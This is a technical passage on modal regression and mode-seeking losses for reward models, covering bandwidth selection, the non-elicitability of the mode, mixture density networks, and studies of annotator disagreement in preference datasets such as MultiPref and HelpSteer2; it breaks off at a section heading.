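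Most of the extra data is needed to cover the many possible inputs, not to find peaks. Ordinary kernel regression for a conditional mean, under the usual smoothness assumptions, has an error of order n^(−2/(d+4)), so halving the error at d = 10 takes 128 times as much data. Estimating peaks multiplies that factor by only 2.8. If a developer paid hundreds of annotators to rate the same response, d would be zero and the peaks in its ratings would be fairly easy to find.

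Compressing the embeddings to a few dimensions would also help with the rate, but it can produce peaks that don't come from disagreement between annotators. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one get the same compressed representation, annotators who agree completely would still produce two peaks, one for each answer. A wide h₁ has the same effect, because it pools ratings of responses that differ in quality.

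Finn and Horta obtain a rate that does not depend on d. To get it, they assume a single mode and quantiles that are linear in the inputs, so their method is no use for finding a second mode.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth along the rating scale, h₂, largely determines how many peaks appear. With h₂ = 0.1, the five ratings in the worked example produce five peaks. With h₂ = 0.5 they produce two, and with h₂ = 1.5 only one, at about 4.07. *The modal age of Statistics* notes that, for a normal kernel, the number of peaks never increases as the bandwidth grows.

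Chen and colleagues choose the bandwidth that gives the smallest prediction set. They widen each estimated peak into an interval reaching a distance ε on both sides, with ε just large enough for the intervals to contain, say, 95% of the ratings. They then minimise

ε · ∫ N(x) dx,

where N(x) is the number of estimated peaks at x. A small bandwidth gives short intervals but many of them, while a large one gives few but long. To avoid overfitting, they find the peaks on one part of the data and measure ε on another.

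For the blunt answer, intervals of ±0.98 around the peaks at 1.5 and 4.5 contain 95% of the ratings and have a total length of 3.9 points. A single interval around the mean must be ±2.4, or 4.8 points long, to contain as many. Chen and colleagues prove that intervals around the peaks are shorter in total whenever the ratings are a mixture of normal curves that are far enough apart. For 95% coverage and the blunt answer's proportions, a gap of about 4.3 standard deviations is enough, and the blunt answer's peaks are 6 standard deviations apart.

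The rule works less well for small minorities. If the second group supplied only 4% of the ratings, a 2.6-point interval around the first group's peak could contain 95% of all ratings, while covering both peaks would still take 3.9 points. Minimising the size would therefore favour a bandwidth wide enough to erase the minority's peak.

Zhou and Huang (2017), in *Bandwidth selection for nonparametric modal regression*, object that someone has to pick the 95%, and that inputs and ratings have no reason to share a bandwidth. In their simulations, a shared bandwidth gave significantly worse results. Their alternative leaves out one data point at a time, estimates the peaks at its input from the others, and computes

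(distance from the left-out rating to the nearest peak)² × (number of peaks)².

They choose the pair of bandwidths with the lowest average. One test used 500 data points and one input dimension, with two equally large clusters six standard deviations apart, as for the blunt answer. The chosen bandwidths gave an average squared Hausdorff error of 0.12. The best possible bandwidths gave 0.08, but finding them requires knowing the true peaks. The best bandwidths for estimating the density as a whole gave 0.47, because they were too narrow and produced false peaks.

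Einbeck and Tutz recommended a rule that combines three bandwidth selectors for density estimation, and judged the results by eye. Zhou and Huang tested the three selectors separately. With three true peaks, each had an error of at least 12.9, compared with 0.25 for Zhou and Huang's own method. This casts doubt on the recommended rule, although they did not test the combination, and it looked reasonable on the traffic data.

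Zhou and Huang's method did much worse when the density had one peak for half of the inputs and two for the rest. Its error was 1.62, compared with 0.48 for the best possible fixed bandwidths. They think the bandwidth should vary with the input in this case, which is also the one that most resembles annotators who disagree only about some responses.

Groups of unequal size are also harder to recover. In *Nonparametric modal regression with missing response observations*, Pérez-González, Cotos-Yáñez and Crujeiras (2025) simulated two clusters with the blunt answer's gap and spread, using 200 data points, one input dimension and a version of Zhou and Huang's criterion. When no ratings were missing, the average squared error was five times as large with a 25% minority as with equal clusters, and almost ten times as large with a 15% minority.

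No selection rule can determine the true number of peaks. *The modal age of Statistics* describes David Donoho's 1988 result that a sample can support a lower bound on the number of peaks but never an upper bound. For any density, there are others that are almost identical but have extra small peaks, and a finite sample isn't enough to distinguish them. Ratings could therefore give good evidence that there are at least two peaks, but not that there are exactly two.

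### Peaks instead of components

Mixture regression is the main alternative for data with several trends. It fits a mixture model in which each component's weight, mean and variance may change with the input x. The most common version assumes a fixed number of components K, constant weights, means that are linear in x, constant variances and normal components. In 2016 Chen and colleagues knew of no method that effectively relaxed all five assumptions. Modal regression needs none of them, and its bandwidth controls complexity, as K does in mixture regression.

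One comparison of modal regression with a mixture model used data whose trends covered only part of the input range. The mixture model had three linear components and came from the best of 10,000 fitting runs. Its lines continued across the whole range, even where no data lay near them, while the modal estimate followed each trend only as far as the data went. The mixture model's prediction set was therefore much larger.

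Chen and colleagues traced the mixture model's trouble to its constant weights, but constant weights may be realistic for annotator groups. If every response goes to a random sample of the same annotators, a group with 40% of the annotators supplies about 40% of the ratings for every response, including those on which all groups agree. A mixture model with constant weights can represent that group even where the group's peak has disappeared. The model would still need a good description of each group's ratings and the right K, which Chen and colleagues consider quite difficult to estimate.

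Modal regression has no comparable way to keep track of a group. Chen and colleagues link peaks at different inputs by running mean-shift from many data points and joining nearby end points with hierarchical clustering, so the links depend only on position. Suppose the developer keeps adding caveats until the second group rates the answer higher than the first group does. The two branches merge and later separate with the groups swapped, so the upper branch starts with the first group's ratings and ends with the second's.

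## Can a neural reward model be trained with a mode-seeking loss?

Kernel density estimates need far too much data when inputs have hundreds of dimensions, and neural networks work much better on such inputs. A developer who wanted modes would therefore probably keep the usual reward model and change only the loss, from squared error to one minimized at a peak of the ratings. For continuous ratings, no loss does this exactly, but an approximation is good enough to train a network. However, a network with one output learns only one peak per response, so the annotators at the other peak lose all influence on the score.

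### Which quantities have a loss of their own

A loss elicits a quantity if, for every distribution in some class, that quantity is the only score that minimises the expected loss. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. A quantity is elicitable if some loss elicits it. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, describe elicitation as the study of which statistics one can compute by minimising an average loss. Developers train reward models by minimising such a loss.

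Under Osband's 1985 test, if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must have that value too. Many quantities fail this test, including the variance. Each group's ratings of the blunt medical answer have a variance of 0.25, but the mixture has a variance of 2.41. A developer can still obtain the variance indirectly by training one output to predict the average of s and another to predict the average of s², then computing E[s²] − E[s]².

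The mode passes Osband's test but is not elicitable. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss elicits the mode across all distributions with a density. That proof relied on densities whose highest peak is so thin that it contains almost no data, which left open whether the result held for more ordinary densities. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that it also holds for continuous densities with a single peak.

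Their argument can start from ratings spread evenly between 1 and 5. Adding a tiny bump at either 2 or 4 makes that score the mode. If a loss elicited the mode, predicting the score with the bump would have a lower expected loss than predicting the other, however small the bump. As the bump shrinks, both distributions approach the even spread, so predicting 2 and predicting 4 must have equal expected loss under the even spread. Repeating the argument for other ranges and other pairs of scores shows that the loss cannot depend on the predicted score.

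Several outputs together can recover the variance where one can't, but Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) prove in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no finite number of outputs can recover the mode if the outputs predict "identifiable" quantities. A quantity is identifiable if some function V(r, s) averages to zero exactly when r is the correct value, as s − r does for the mean. Nearly all familiar statistics are identifiable, including averages and quantiles.

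In the proof, fixing k such quantities puts k linear constraints on the weights of the curves in a mixture. With enough curves, one can still shift weight between them until a different curve has the highest peak, without changing any of the k quantities. The theorem holds even for mixtures of normal curves with equal variances, but it does not cover models that fix the number of curves in advance.

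Whole-number ratings are an exception. For them, 0-1 loss, which is 0 if r = s and 1 otherwise, elicits the mode, because its expected value is 1 − P(s = r). But a network can't be trained on this loss by gradient descent, because a small change in its output usually leaves the loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 4.3 and 4.4 both have a loss of 1 for every whole-number rating.

For continuous ratings, a loss could count a score as correct if it lies within ε of the rating. The best score under this loss is the midpoint of the interval of width 2ε that contains the most ratings, which is close to the mode when ε is small. With limited data, the estimate can be unreliable. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 values from a mixture with 75% in a wide curve and 25% in a narrow one with a slightly higher peak. For ε of 0.1 or less, the estimate was nearer the higher peak in only 424 to 447 of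 1,000 trials. This test is hard because the peaks differ in height by only about 3%.

### The kernel loss

Feng, Fan and Suykens (2017), in *A Statistical Learning Approach to Modal Regression*, replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth kernel. Their loss is

ℓ(r, s) = (1/h) · [1 − φ((s − r)/h)],

where h is the bandwidth and φ is a symmetric bump of height 1, such as φ(u) = exp(−u²/2). A score near the rating costs almost nothing. Beyond a few bandwidths, every miss costs about the same.

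Minimising the average loss for one response means maximising the average of φ((s − r)/h)/h, which is, up to a constant, a kernel density estimate of the ratings at r. The best score is therefore the location of the highest peak in the conditional density after blurring by h. Feng and colleagues prove that the error from blurring, measured in density, is at most of order h². A developer can approach the true mode by shrinking h as the data grow. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because no single value of h gives the exact mode for every distribution.

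With a large bandwidth, by contrast, the loss is approximately squared error times a constant. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2019) explain in *Kernel Selection for Modal Linear Regression* that exp(−u²/2) is approximately 1 − u²/2 when u is small. The loss then becomes approximately (s − r)²/(2h³).

For the blunt answer, 60% of ratings centre on 4.5 and 40% on 1.5. Blurring raises each group's variance from 0.25 to 0.25 + h², with these results:

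| Bandwidth h | Best score | Other local minimum of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 4.44 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 3.58 | none |
| 5 | 3.33 | none |
| 10 | 3.31 | none |

Minimizing the loss gives a peak when the bandwidth is small and almost exactly the mean of 3.3 when it is large. Feng and colleagues observed the same change in a simulation with 200 data points, where their fitted curve followed the conditional mode at a bandwidth of 0.05 and the conditional mean at a bandwidth of 10.

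Researchers usually choose the bandwidth h by cross-validation. Sasaki, Sakai and Kanamori (2020), in *Robust modal regression with direct gradient approximation of modal regression risk*, object that the loss depends on h, so it is unclear what cross-validation should compare. Searching over many values of h also takes a lot of computation for a large network.

Their own method avoids this loss. One network estimates the slope of the log-density, and a second network uses that slope to move its predictions toward higher density. They believe it was the first use of neural networks for modal regression. They tested it on nine benchmark datasets with up to 515,345 rows, scoring each method by how densely the test data clustered around its predictions. The mode-seeking network scored higher on average than least squares on all nine datasets and than least absolute deviations on six. Networks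 can therefore learn a mode at a realistic scale, though these were ordinary regression problems with no known groups to recover.

### Why the starting point can decide the result

During training, each rating pulls the score towards itself. Under squared error, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. Under the kernel loss with a normal kernel, it is

(1/h²) · u · exp(−u²/2), with u = |s − r|/h.

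A rating's pull on the score is strongest at a distance of one bandwidth and fades quickly beyond that. Suppose the bandwidth h is 0.5 and the network currently scores the blunt answer 1.5. A rating of 4.5 is six bandwidths away and pulls less than a millionth as hard as a rating of 2, so the 60% of annotators who like the answer can do almost nothing to move the score out of the lower peak.

Single-mode methods are designed to resist outliers in this way. Feng and colleagues measure this resistance by the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Drawing on earlier work by Huber, they expect this share typically to exceed 49% if the sample alone determines the bandwidth. An estimator this resistant can also ignore a group of annotators who supply 40% of the data.

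Yamasaki and Tanaka suggest restarting the search from many points. This takes little compute for linear models, but for a large reward model every restart is another training run. Even the best run could end on the wrong peak for some responses.

Sasaki and colleagues instead begin by training the network with squared or absolute error. For the blunt answer, squared error gives a starting score of 3.3. With h = 0.5, the dividing line between the two minima is at about 2.9, so the score would then rise to 4.5. If the groups were the same size, the starting score and the dividing line would both be 3.0, and small errors in this first stage would determine which group's score the network ended up near.

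Those errors vary from one input to the next, so the network can match different groups' ratings on different prompts, or on two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a cautious version of the medical answer gets ratings near 1.5 from the first group and 4.5 from the second. A network that matches the first group on the blunt version and the second group on the cautious one scores both at 4.5, although a typical annotator in either group rates them three points apart.

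### One output, one group

Even if training always found the best score for every response, the network would still output only one mode. The reward for the blunt answer would leave out the other 40% of annotators instead of averaging in their scores, so their view of that answer would not affect a language model trained on this reward. If they disliked the answer even more, the mean would fall but the mode would stay the same.

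The group that remains need not be the majority. When groups are well separated and their ratings follow normal curves, the height of a group's peak is approximately

0.4 × (share of ratings) / (standard deviation).

Suppose the first group agrees less about the blunt answer, so that its ratings have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5. Its 60% share then produces a peak of height 0.24, while the second group's 40% share still produces a peak of height 0.32. The global mode is now 1.5, the minority's rating. With a 60/40 split, the minority has the higher peak whenever the majority's ratings are more than 1.5 times as spread out as the minority's.

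In this example, the bandwidth can also determine which group's score has the smallest loss. The best score is near 1.5 with h = 0.5 but near 4.4 with h = 1, because blurring flattens a narrow peak more than a wide one. The result also depends on where training starts. A network that began at the mean of 3.3 would move to the upper peak even with h = 0.5, although the lower peak has the smaller loss.

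Whole-number ratings have the same problem. If everyone in the second group rates the answer 1 and the first group splits evenly between 4 and 5, the most common rating is 1, even though most annotators like the answer.

### Networks that return several modes

A network has to represent more than one number per response if it is to keep both groups. Finn and Horta list methods for several modes only among nonparametric approaches such as kernel density estimation. Pan, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *An implicit function learning approach for parametric modal regression*, developed one for neural networks. Their network takes a candidate rating s as an input alongside x, which again stands for the prompt and response together. It outputs a number f(x, s) that should be zero when s is a mode. The loss for one observed rating is

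l(x, s) = f(x, s)² + (∂f(x, s)/∂s + 1)².

f should measure how far s is below or above the mode that produced it. For the blunt answer, f should be about 1.5 − s near the lower peak and 4.5 − s near the upper one. Both expressions have a slope of −1, which the second term of the loss encourages. Between the peaks, f has to rise from negative to positive, so it also crosses zero somewhere near 3. The slope there is positive, which makes the second term large and distinguishes this crossing from a mode.

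To find the modes for a new input, Pan and colleagues calculate l at 200 evenly spaced values of s and keep the local minima. They do not have to choose the number of modes in advance, but an optional penalty on the second derivative of f gives them some control over it. If the absolute value of that derivative never exceeds u, two modes must be at least 2/u apart, so a stronger penalty allows fewer modes. In a test with 80% of the data at one mode and 20% at the other, the network found both modes without the penalty but needed it to reliably tell which was more common.

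The method does not estimate the share of annotators at each mode. Its derivation assumes normal noise around every mode, so if a group's ratings are skewed, the point where f crosses zero may not be the exact peak.

The most common alternative is a mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994. For each input, the network outputs the weights, means and variances of K normal curves. Training minimises

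−log Σₖ wₖ(x) · N(s; μₖ(x), vₖ(x)).

This loss fits the whole conditional density, and a separate search then finds the peaks. A developer could convert a reward model by giving its last layer 3K outputs instead of one, with a weight, a mean and a variance for each of K components. For the blunt answer and K = 2, the correct outputs would be weights of 0.6 and 0.4, means of 4.5 and 1.5, and variances of 0.25. Unlike Pan and colleagues' method, this approach keeps the group sizes as weights, but the developer has to choose K.

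Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches and kernel density estimation on artificial data. In the simplest test, 4,000 points lay around a circle, so most inputs had two modes. A second test used two circles and had up to four modes per input. A third used the two-circle data with the input encoded as 128 binary features.

Mixture density networks performed poorly with two components, even when there were only two modes. With three or four components they did well on one circle but much worse on two, and their results varied more between runs. Kernel density estimation got worse with more modes and with more features. The implicit method was stable in all three tests and matched the mixture networks on the 128-feature data.

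These results are less relevant to reward models than they may seem. The 128 features still encode a single number, whereas text varies in many ways at once. The modes were also up to 20 standard deviations apart on the single circle, compared with six for the blunt answer. Most importantly, Pan and colleagues measured the distance from one randomly chosen predicted mode to the nearest true mode, so a method that always found one group and missed the other would get a perfect score.

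Their test with insurance data is closer to the annotator problem, because it hides the variable that separates two groups. They trained an ordinary regression model to predict people's medical charges, switched everyone's smoking status, and added the model's new predictions to the data. They then deleted the smoking variable, which left two plausible charges for each person. The implicit method predicted one of the two much more accurately than squared-error regression, although it took longer to learn. Mixture density networks and kernel density estimation did well on one error measure but not on the other. But a regression model generated half of the targets, so those targets were probably less noisy than human ratings.

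### Another meaning of "mode-seeking"

Researchers also use "mode-seeking" to describe reverse KL divergence, which appears in the final stage of RLHF. That stage amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where the exact solution π* is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/τ). If π is too simple to match π*, minimising this divergence tends to concentrate π on one peak of π* instead of spreading it across all of them.

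Those peaks are in the distribution of responses, not of ratings. The procedure also takes the reward as given, so if a reward model has already averaged two groups' ratings into a score of 3.3, reverse KL cannot separate them.

### Has anyone tried it on human preferences?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted modal regression to human preference labels. A simple first experiment would be to replace squared error with the kernel loss in reward models fitted to ratings, such as those of Wang and colleagues. The same substitution is not possible in Bradley-Terry training, which does not use ratings.

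The nearest published work is probably *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which replaces the single score with a network that samples from a distribution of scores. For one prompt and response, 100 samples formed several clusters. A conventional reward model gave one fixed score, and 100 scores from a language model judge formed a single peak. This was a single illustrative example, and it did not test whether the clusters matched groups of people.

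Other reward models represent disagreement without looking for peaks in the ratings. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a normal curve with its own mean and variance. A normal curve has only one peak, so fitting one to the blunt answer's ratings would put that peak at 3.3, where there are almost no ratings. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) aims to recover several reward functions, but it infers a hidden variable for each annotator from several of their comparisons instead of using modal regression.

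## With ratings, does each mode correspond to a group of annotators?

A method that finds every peak in the ratings may not have found the groups, because two groups can share a peak and one group can produce two. Ratings are still the most favorable data for modal regression, because they show how much an annotator likes a response, not just which of two responses the annotator prefers.

### How far apart two groups must be

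Take two equally large groups whose ratings follow normal curves with the same standard deviation. Measure every distance in standard deviations, starting from the midpoint between the groups, so that the group averages lie at −a and a. The density is

g(s) = ½ φ(s + a) + ½ φ(s − a),

where φ is the standard normal density. By symmetry the slope at the midpoint is zero, so the midpoint is either a peak or a valley, depending on the curvature. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) works out the second derivative, which simplifies to

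g″(0) = (a² − 1) · φ(a).

If a is greater than 1, the curve bends upwards at the midpoint and has one peak on each side. Otherwise, its only peak is at the midpoint. The group averages must therefore be more than two standard deviations apart to produce two peaks.

For groups with a standard deviation of 0.5, like those that rated the blunt medical answer, that means a difference of more than one point. If two such groups had averages of 3.1 and 3.9, their combined ratings would have a single peak at 3.5, which is also the mean, so modal regression would give the same answer as squared error.

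Groups of unequal size need a larger gap. According to *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, two normal curves with equal spread can have two peaks only if the gap exceeds two standard deviations, and then only if the groups' shares fall within a certain range. Setting the slope of the density to zero gives the limits of that range. For a gap of d standard deviations, the smaller group has its own peak only if its share, divided by the larger group's share, exceeds

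u/(d − u) · exp(d²/2 − d·u), with u = (d + √(d² − 4))/2.

| Gap in standard deviations | Smallest share that has its own peak |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 38% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 3.5 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.3% |

*Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) also puts the limit at about 20% for a gap of three. It gives a simpler test too, which guarantees two peaks if the smaller share times exp(d²/8) is at least 1, where d is the gap. This test is stricter than necessary, since it requires a share of 32% for a gap of three.

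Unequal spreads also make peaks harder to separate. Suppose one group's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other's have a standard deviation of 1. By the same calculation, the gap must exceed about 1.2 points to produce two peaks, however the annotators are divided between the groups. If the groups are equally large, the gap must exceed about 1.6 points, compared with 1 point when both standard deviations are 0.5. At a gap of 1.5 points, there are two peaks only if the group with the more scattered ratings makes up between 64% and 80% of the annotators.

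These conditions only establish that a second peak exists. Modal regression also produces prediction intervals, and for these to be shorter than an interval around the mean, the groups must be further apart. The theorem that Chen and colleagues prove about this covers K normal groups and intervals that contain a share 1 − α of the ratings, with α below 0.1. The groups with the lowest and highest averages must each supply more than a share α of the ratings. The main condition is

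(smallest gap between group averages) / (largest standard deviation) > 1.1 · K/(K − 1) · z,

where z is 1.96 for 95% coverage. A further condition becomes stricter as the groups become more numerous or more unequal in size, but it never matters for two groups at 95% coverage. The required gap is then 4.3 standard deviations. For three equally large groups it is 3.2.

The threshold isn't overcautious, since a direct calculation for two equal groups also shows that the intervals around the peaks become shorter when the groups are about 4.3 standard deviations apart. If two equal groups are between 2 and 4.3 standard deviations apart, their ratings have two peaks, but Chen and colleagues' rule would favor a bandwidth wide enough to merge them, because it picks the bandwidth with the smallest prediction set.

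### The same peaks can come from different groups

Now suppose the groups are far enough apart that every peak is easy to find. Half of the annotators rate the blunt medical answer near 4.5 and half rate it near 1.5. The chatbot's joke divides them equally, with the same two peaks. At least three populations would produce these ratings:

| Population | Share of annotators | Blunt answer | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
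| Aligned | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Opposed | 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| | 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Independent | 25% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| | 25% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| | 25% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In all three populations, the conditional law at each prompt is

p(s | x, y) = ½ · N(s; 4.5, 0.5²) + ½ · N(s; 1.5, 0.5²).

The peaks have the same positions, heights and areas across the populations, so no method that uses only the conditional distributions can tell the populations apart, even with unlimited data. These distributions also don't determine the number of groups, since the independent population has four.

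A developer might assume that the two high peaks belong to the same people, and build one reward function from the high peaks and another from the low peaks. If the people who gave high ratings on one prompt gave low ratings on the other, neither reward function describes anyone. With ten prompts that each have two equal peaks, there are 512 ways to combine the peaks into two groups.

Chen and colleagues suggest two extra quantities that make peaks more like mixture components. A peak's modal proportion is the share of data points that belong to it, and its modal dispersion is their average squared distance from it. Neither helps here, because every peak has the same proportion and dispersion in all three populations.

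Unequal group sizes can help, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose 60% of ratings are at the high peak for both the blunt answer and the joke. If the developer knows there are exactly two groups and both rate every response, the larger group must have given the high ratings both times. Without that knowledge, the share of annotators who like both responses could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

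Anonymous labels do not show how one person's ratings of different responses are related. The correlation between an annotator's ratings of the blunt answer and the joke is 0.9 in the aligned population, −0.9 in the opposed one and zero in the independent one. Measuring this correlation requires labels linked to annotators.

A single group of annotators can produce two peaks if a prompt is ambiguous and each annotator reads it one way on some days and another way on others.

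### What a five-point scale does to the peaks

Real annotators usually choose a whole number from 1 to 5, so there is no smooth density with peaks to find. Statisticians often treat such a rating as a continuous opinion cut into categories. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use this approach for graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". For a rating k from 1 to 5, the basic model is

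P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − r),

where r is the response's score and the thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ < ζ₄ mark where one rating gives way to the next.

Rounding leaves the blunt answer's two peaks visible. With its original 60/40 split, about 20% of annotators would choose 1, 19% would choose 2, 2% would choose 3, 29% would choose 4 and 30% would choose 5. But rounding can hide groups that are closer together. Suppose two equally large groups have average opinions of 3.6 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The averages are 2.7 standard deviations apart, which is enough for two peaks before rounding. After rounding, 63% of the ratings are 4 and the rest are split evenly between 3 and 5, so only one peak remains. The ends of the scale can also hide groups, since annotators who like an answer and those who love it may all choose 5.

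Thresholds can also create peaks. Suppose there is one group, its opinions of a response have a single peak, and its members avoid the neutral rating of 3. In the model, this makes the interval between the second and third thresholds narrow. With a score of 0 and thresholds at −3, −0.2, 0.2 and 3, the five ratings have probabilities of about 5%, 40%, 10%, 40% and 5%. A mode-seeking method would find two peaks, at 2 and 4, even though there is only one group.

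Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds from data instead of setting them by hand, but they use the same thresholds for all annotators, even though people use rating scales differently. If generous annotators give a 5 whenever strict ones give a 3, the ratings will have two peaks even though everyone ranks the responses in the same order. Differences in scale use can also hide a real disagreement, because strict annotators who love a response and generous ones who merely like it may all rate it 4.

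With only a few ratings per response, two groups are also hard to distinguish from a general spread of opinion. If three annotators rated the blunt answer, with ratings rounded as above, their highest and lowest ratings would differ by at least three points about 62% of the time. This would still happen 48% of the time if there were no groups and annotators were spread evenly over all five ratings. If a group made up 10% of the annotators, three randomly chosen annotators would include none of its members 73% of the time.

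### How often annotators disagree, and why

The best evidence about disagreement over chatbot responses comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied the individual annotations behind two datasets. Earlier public preference datasets either had only one annotator per example or were released with the annotations already merged.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair and said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues numbered the ratings from 1 to 5. They restored the samples that the dataset's makers had removed for high disagreement, which gave them about 12,000 pairs. They turned the ratings into preferences by subtracting one response's rating from the other's, and counted a difference of one point as slight and a larger one as significant.

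A pair of responses has diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the team read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labeled 50 new examples per dataset, with moderate agreement about which causes applied. These are the most common ones:

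| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Annotators can disagree about a single example for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements and annotator errors explain few. In their analysis, factors such as length, technical depth and ambiguity influence more than 75% of disagreements.

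Of these causes, length could divide annotators into fairly stable groups, because someone who likes long answers to one question may well like them elsewhere. Ambiguous prompts and mistakes are less likely to do so. Knowing how a person read one vague request doesn't help much in predicting how they will read the next, and whether an annotator notices a factual error may depend on the subject. The list of causes doesn't show whether such groups exist, because the team classified examples and didn't track annotators across them.

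### Ordinary reward models give decisive scores

Zhang and colleagues next examined how reward models score divisive pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry models on both datasets and a squared-error model on HelpSteer2's ratings, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how strongly models trained on merged labels favored their preferred response in held-out pairs. For Bradley-Terry models, the figure is the predicted probability that this response is better. For the squared-error model, it is the difference between the two predicted ratings.

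| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, Bradley-Terry | HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry | HelpSteer2, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.811 |
| Most annotators see a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.412 |
| Preferences diverge | 0.798 | 0.722 | 0.706 |
| Both responses have strong supporters | 0.820 | 0.731 | 0.834 |

On MultiPref, the model was slightly more decisive when annotators disagreed than when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly less decisive overall when they disagreed, but the squared-error model favored one response most strongly when each response had annotators who strongly preferred it.

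Merging the labels is only part of the reason. In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotator's label should predict a more even split for a diverging pair. Training on all the MultiPref labels did make the predictions less extreme, but they were still nearly the same for agreed pairs (0.669) and diverging pairs (0.663).

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a related weakness using a different kind of label. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in a pair. The predictions of a popular open reward model correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The test had only 150 pairs, and the annotators were guessing at other people's preferences.

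Language models that act as judges also tend to pick a winner even when annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that one standard judging prompt produced a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed.

### Predicting the whole distribution of ratings

A reward model can represent disagreement better if it predicts how often annotators will choose each rating. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on HelpSteer2 to output five probabilities, one per rating. They minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the distribution of annotators' ratings. They looked for divisive responses by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5.

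The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair receives a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair without such disagreement. Guessing gives 0.5. The model that predicts the whole distribution reached 0.648, while single-value models scored between 0.481 and 0.489. Models that predict only a mean and a variance reached at most 0.582 on the same dataset. The whole-distribution model was slightly worse at picking the response that annotators preferred, doing so 65.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% to 68.3% for single-value models.

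An AUROC of 0.648 means that the model ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order. The disagreement score is also a poor test for two peaks. It would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the rounded blunt answer and 0.04, which is not much lower, for a population spread evenly over the five ratings. If half of the annotators chose 2 and half chose 4, the score would be zero despite the two distinct peaks.

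More fundamentally, the model detects disagreement but does not identify groups. It would give the same predictions for the aligned, opposed and independent populations, because their ratings have the same distribution at every prompt.

Detecting disagreement is still useful. Zhang and colleagues applied the model to WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21, some systems had complied with a request and others had refused. Another eight were ambiguous. The team suggests removing such prompts from general benchmarks, where the judge may penalize a reasonable policy such as asking for clarification.

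Later studies also find that models can predict disagreement, but only partly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance on three datasets. Models trained on the distribution of ratings often did better than models trained to predict the variance directly, likely in part because a variance computed from a few ratings is very noisy.

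In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) obtained weaker results on HelpSteer2. They asked language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would prefer each response. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was at most 0.23. For two smaller models fine-tuned on human labels, it was close to zero. The language models date from around early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

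They also tested items on which at least a third of annotators took the minority view. The smaller models' predictions for these items were off by only 9 to 11 percentage points on average, while the best result for a language model was 18. But a model that always predicted an even split would be off by at most 17 points on such items, so the smaller models' low error does not show that they detected the disagreements. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers did worse than their ordinary counterparts in most comparisons on these items. In a small sample from the study's other datasets, they tended to predict as if everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way.

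The choice of distribution can also determine which peaks a model can show. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) predicts the mean and standard deviation of continuous emotion ratings and converts them into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on a bounded scale. Its predictions were usually much closer to the distribution of the annotators' ratings than to a flat distribution. But the comparison also replaced the annotators' ratings with a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance, so it could not test whether the peaks were in the right places. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a response on a scale from 1 to 5, one near 2 and the other near 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The matching Beta distribution has one peak, at 3, where there are almost no ratings.

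### Why averaging quantiles can erase the peaks

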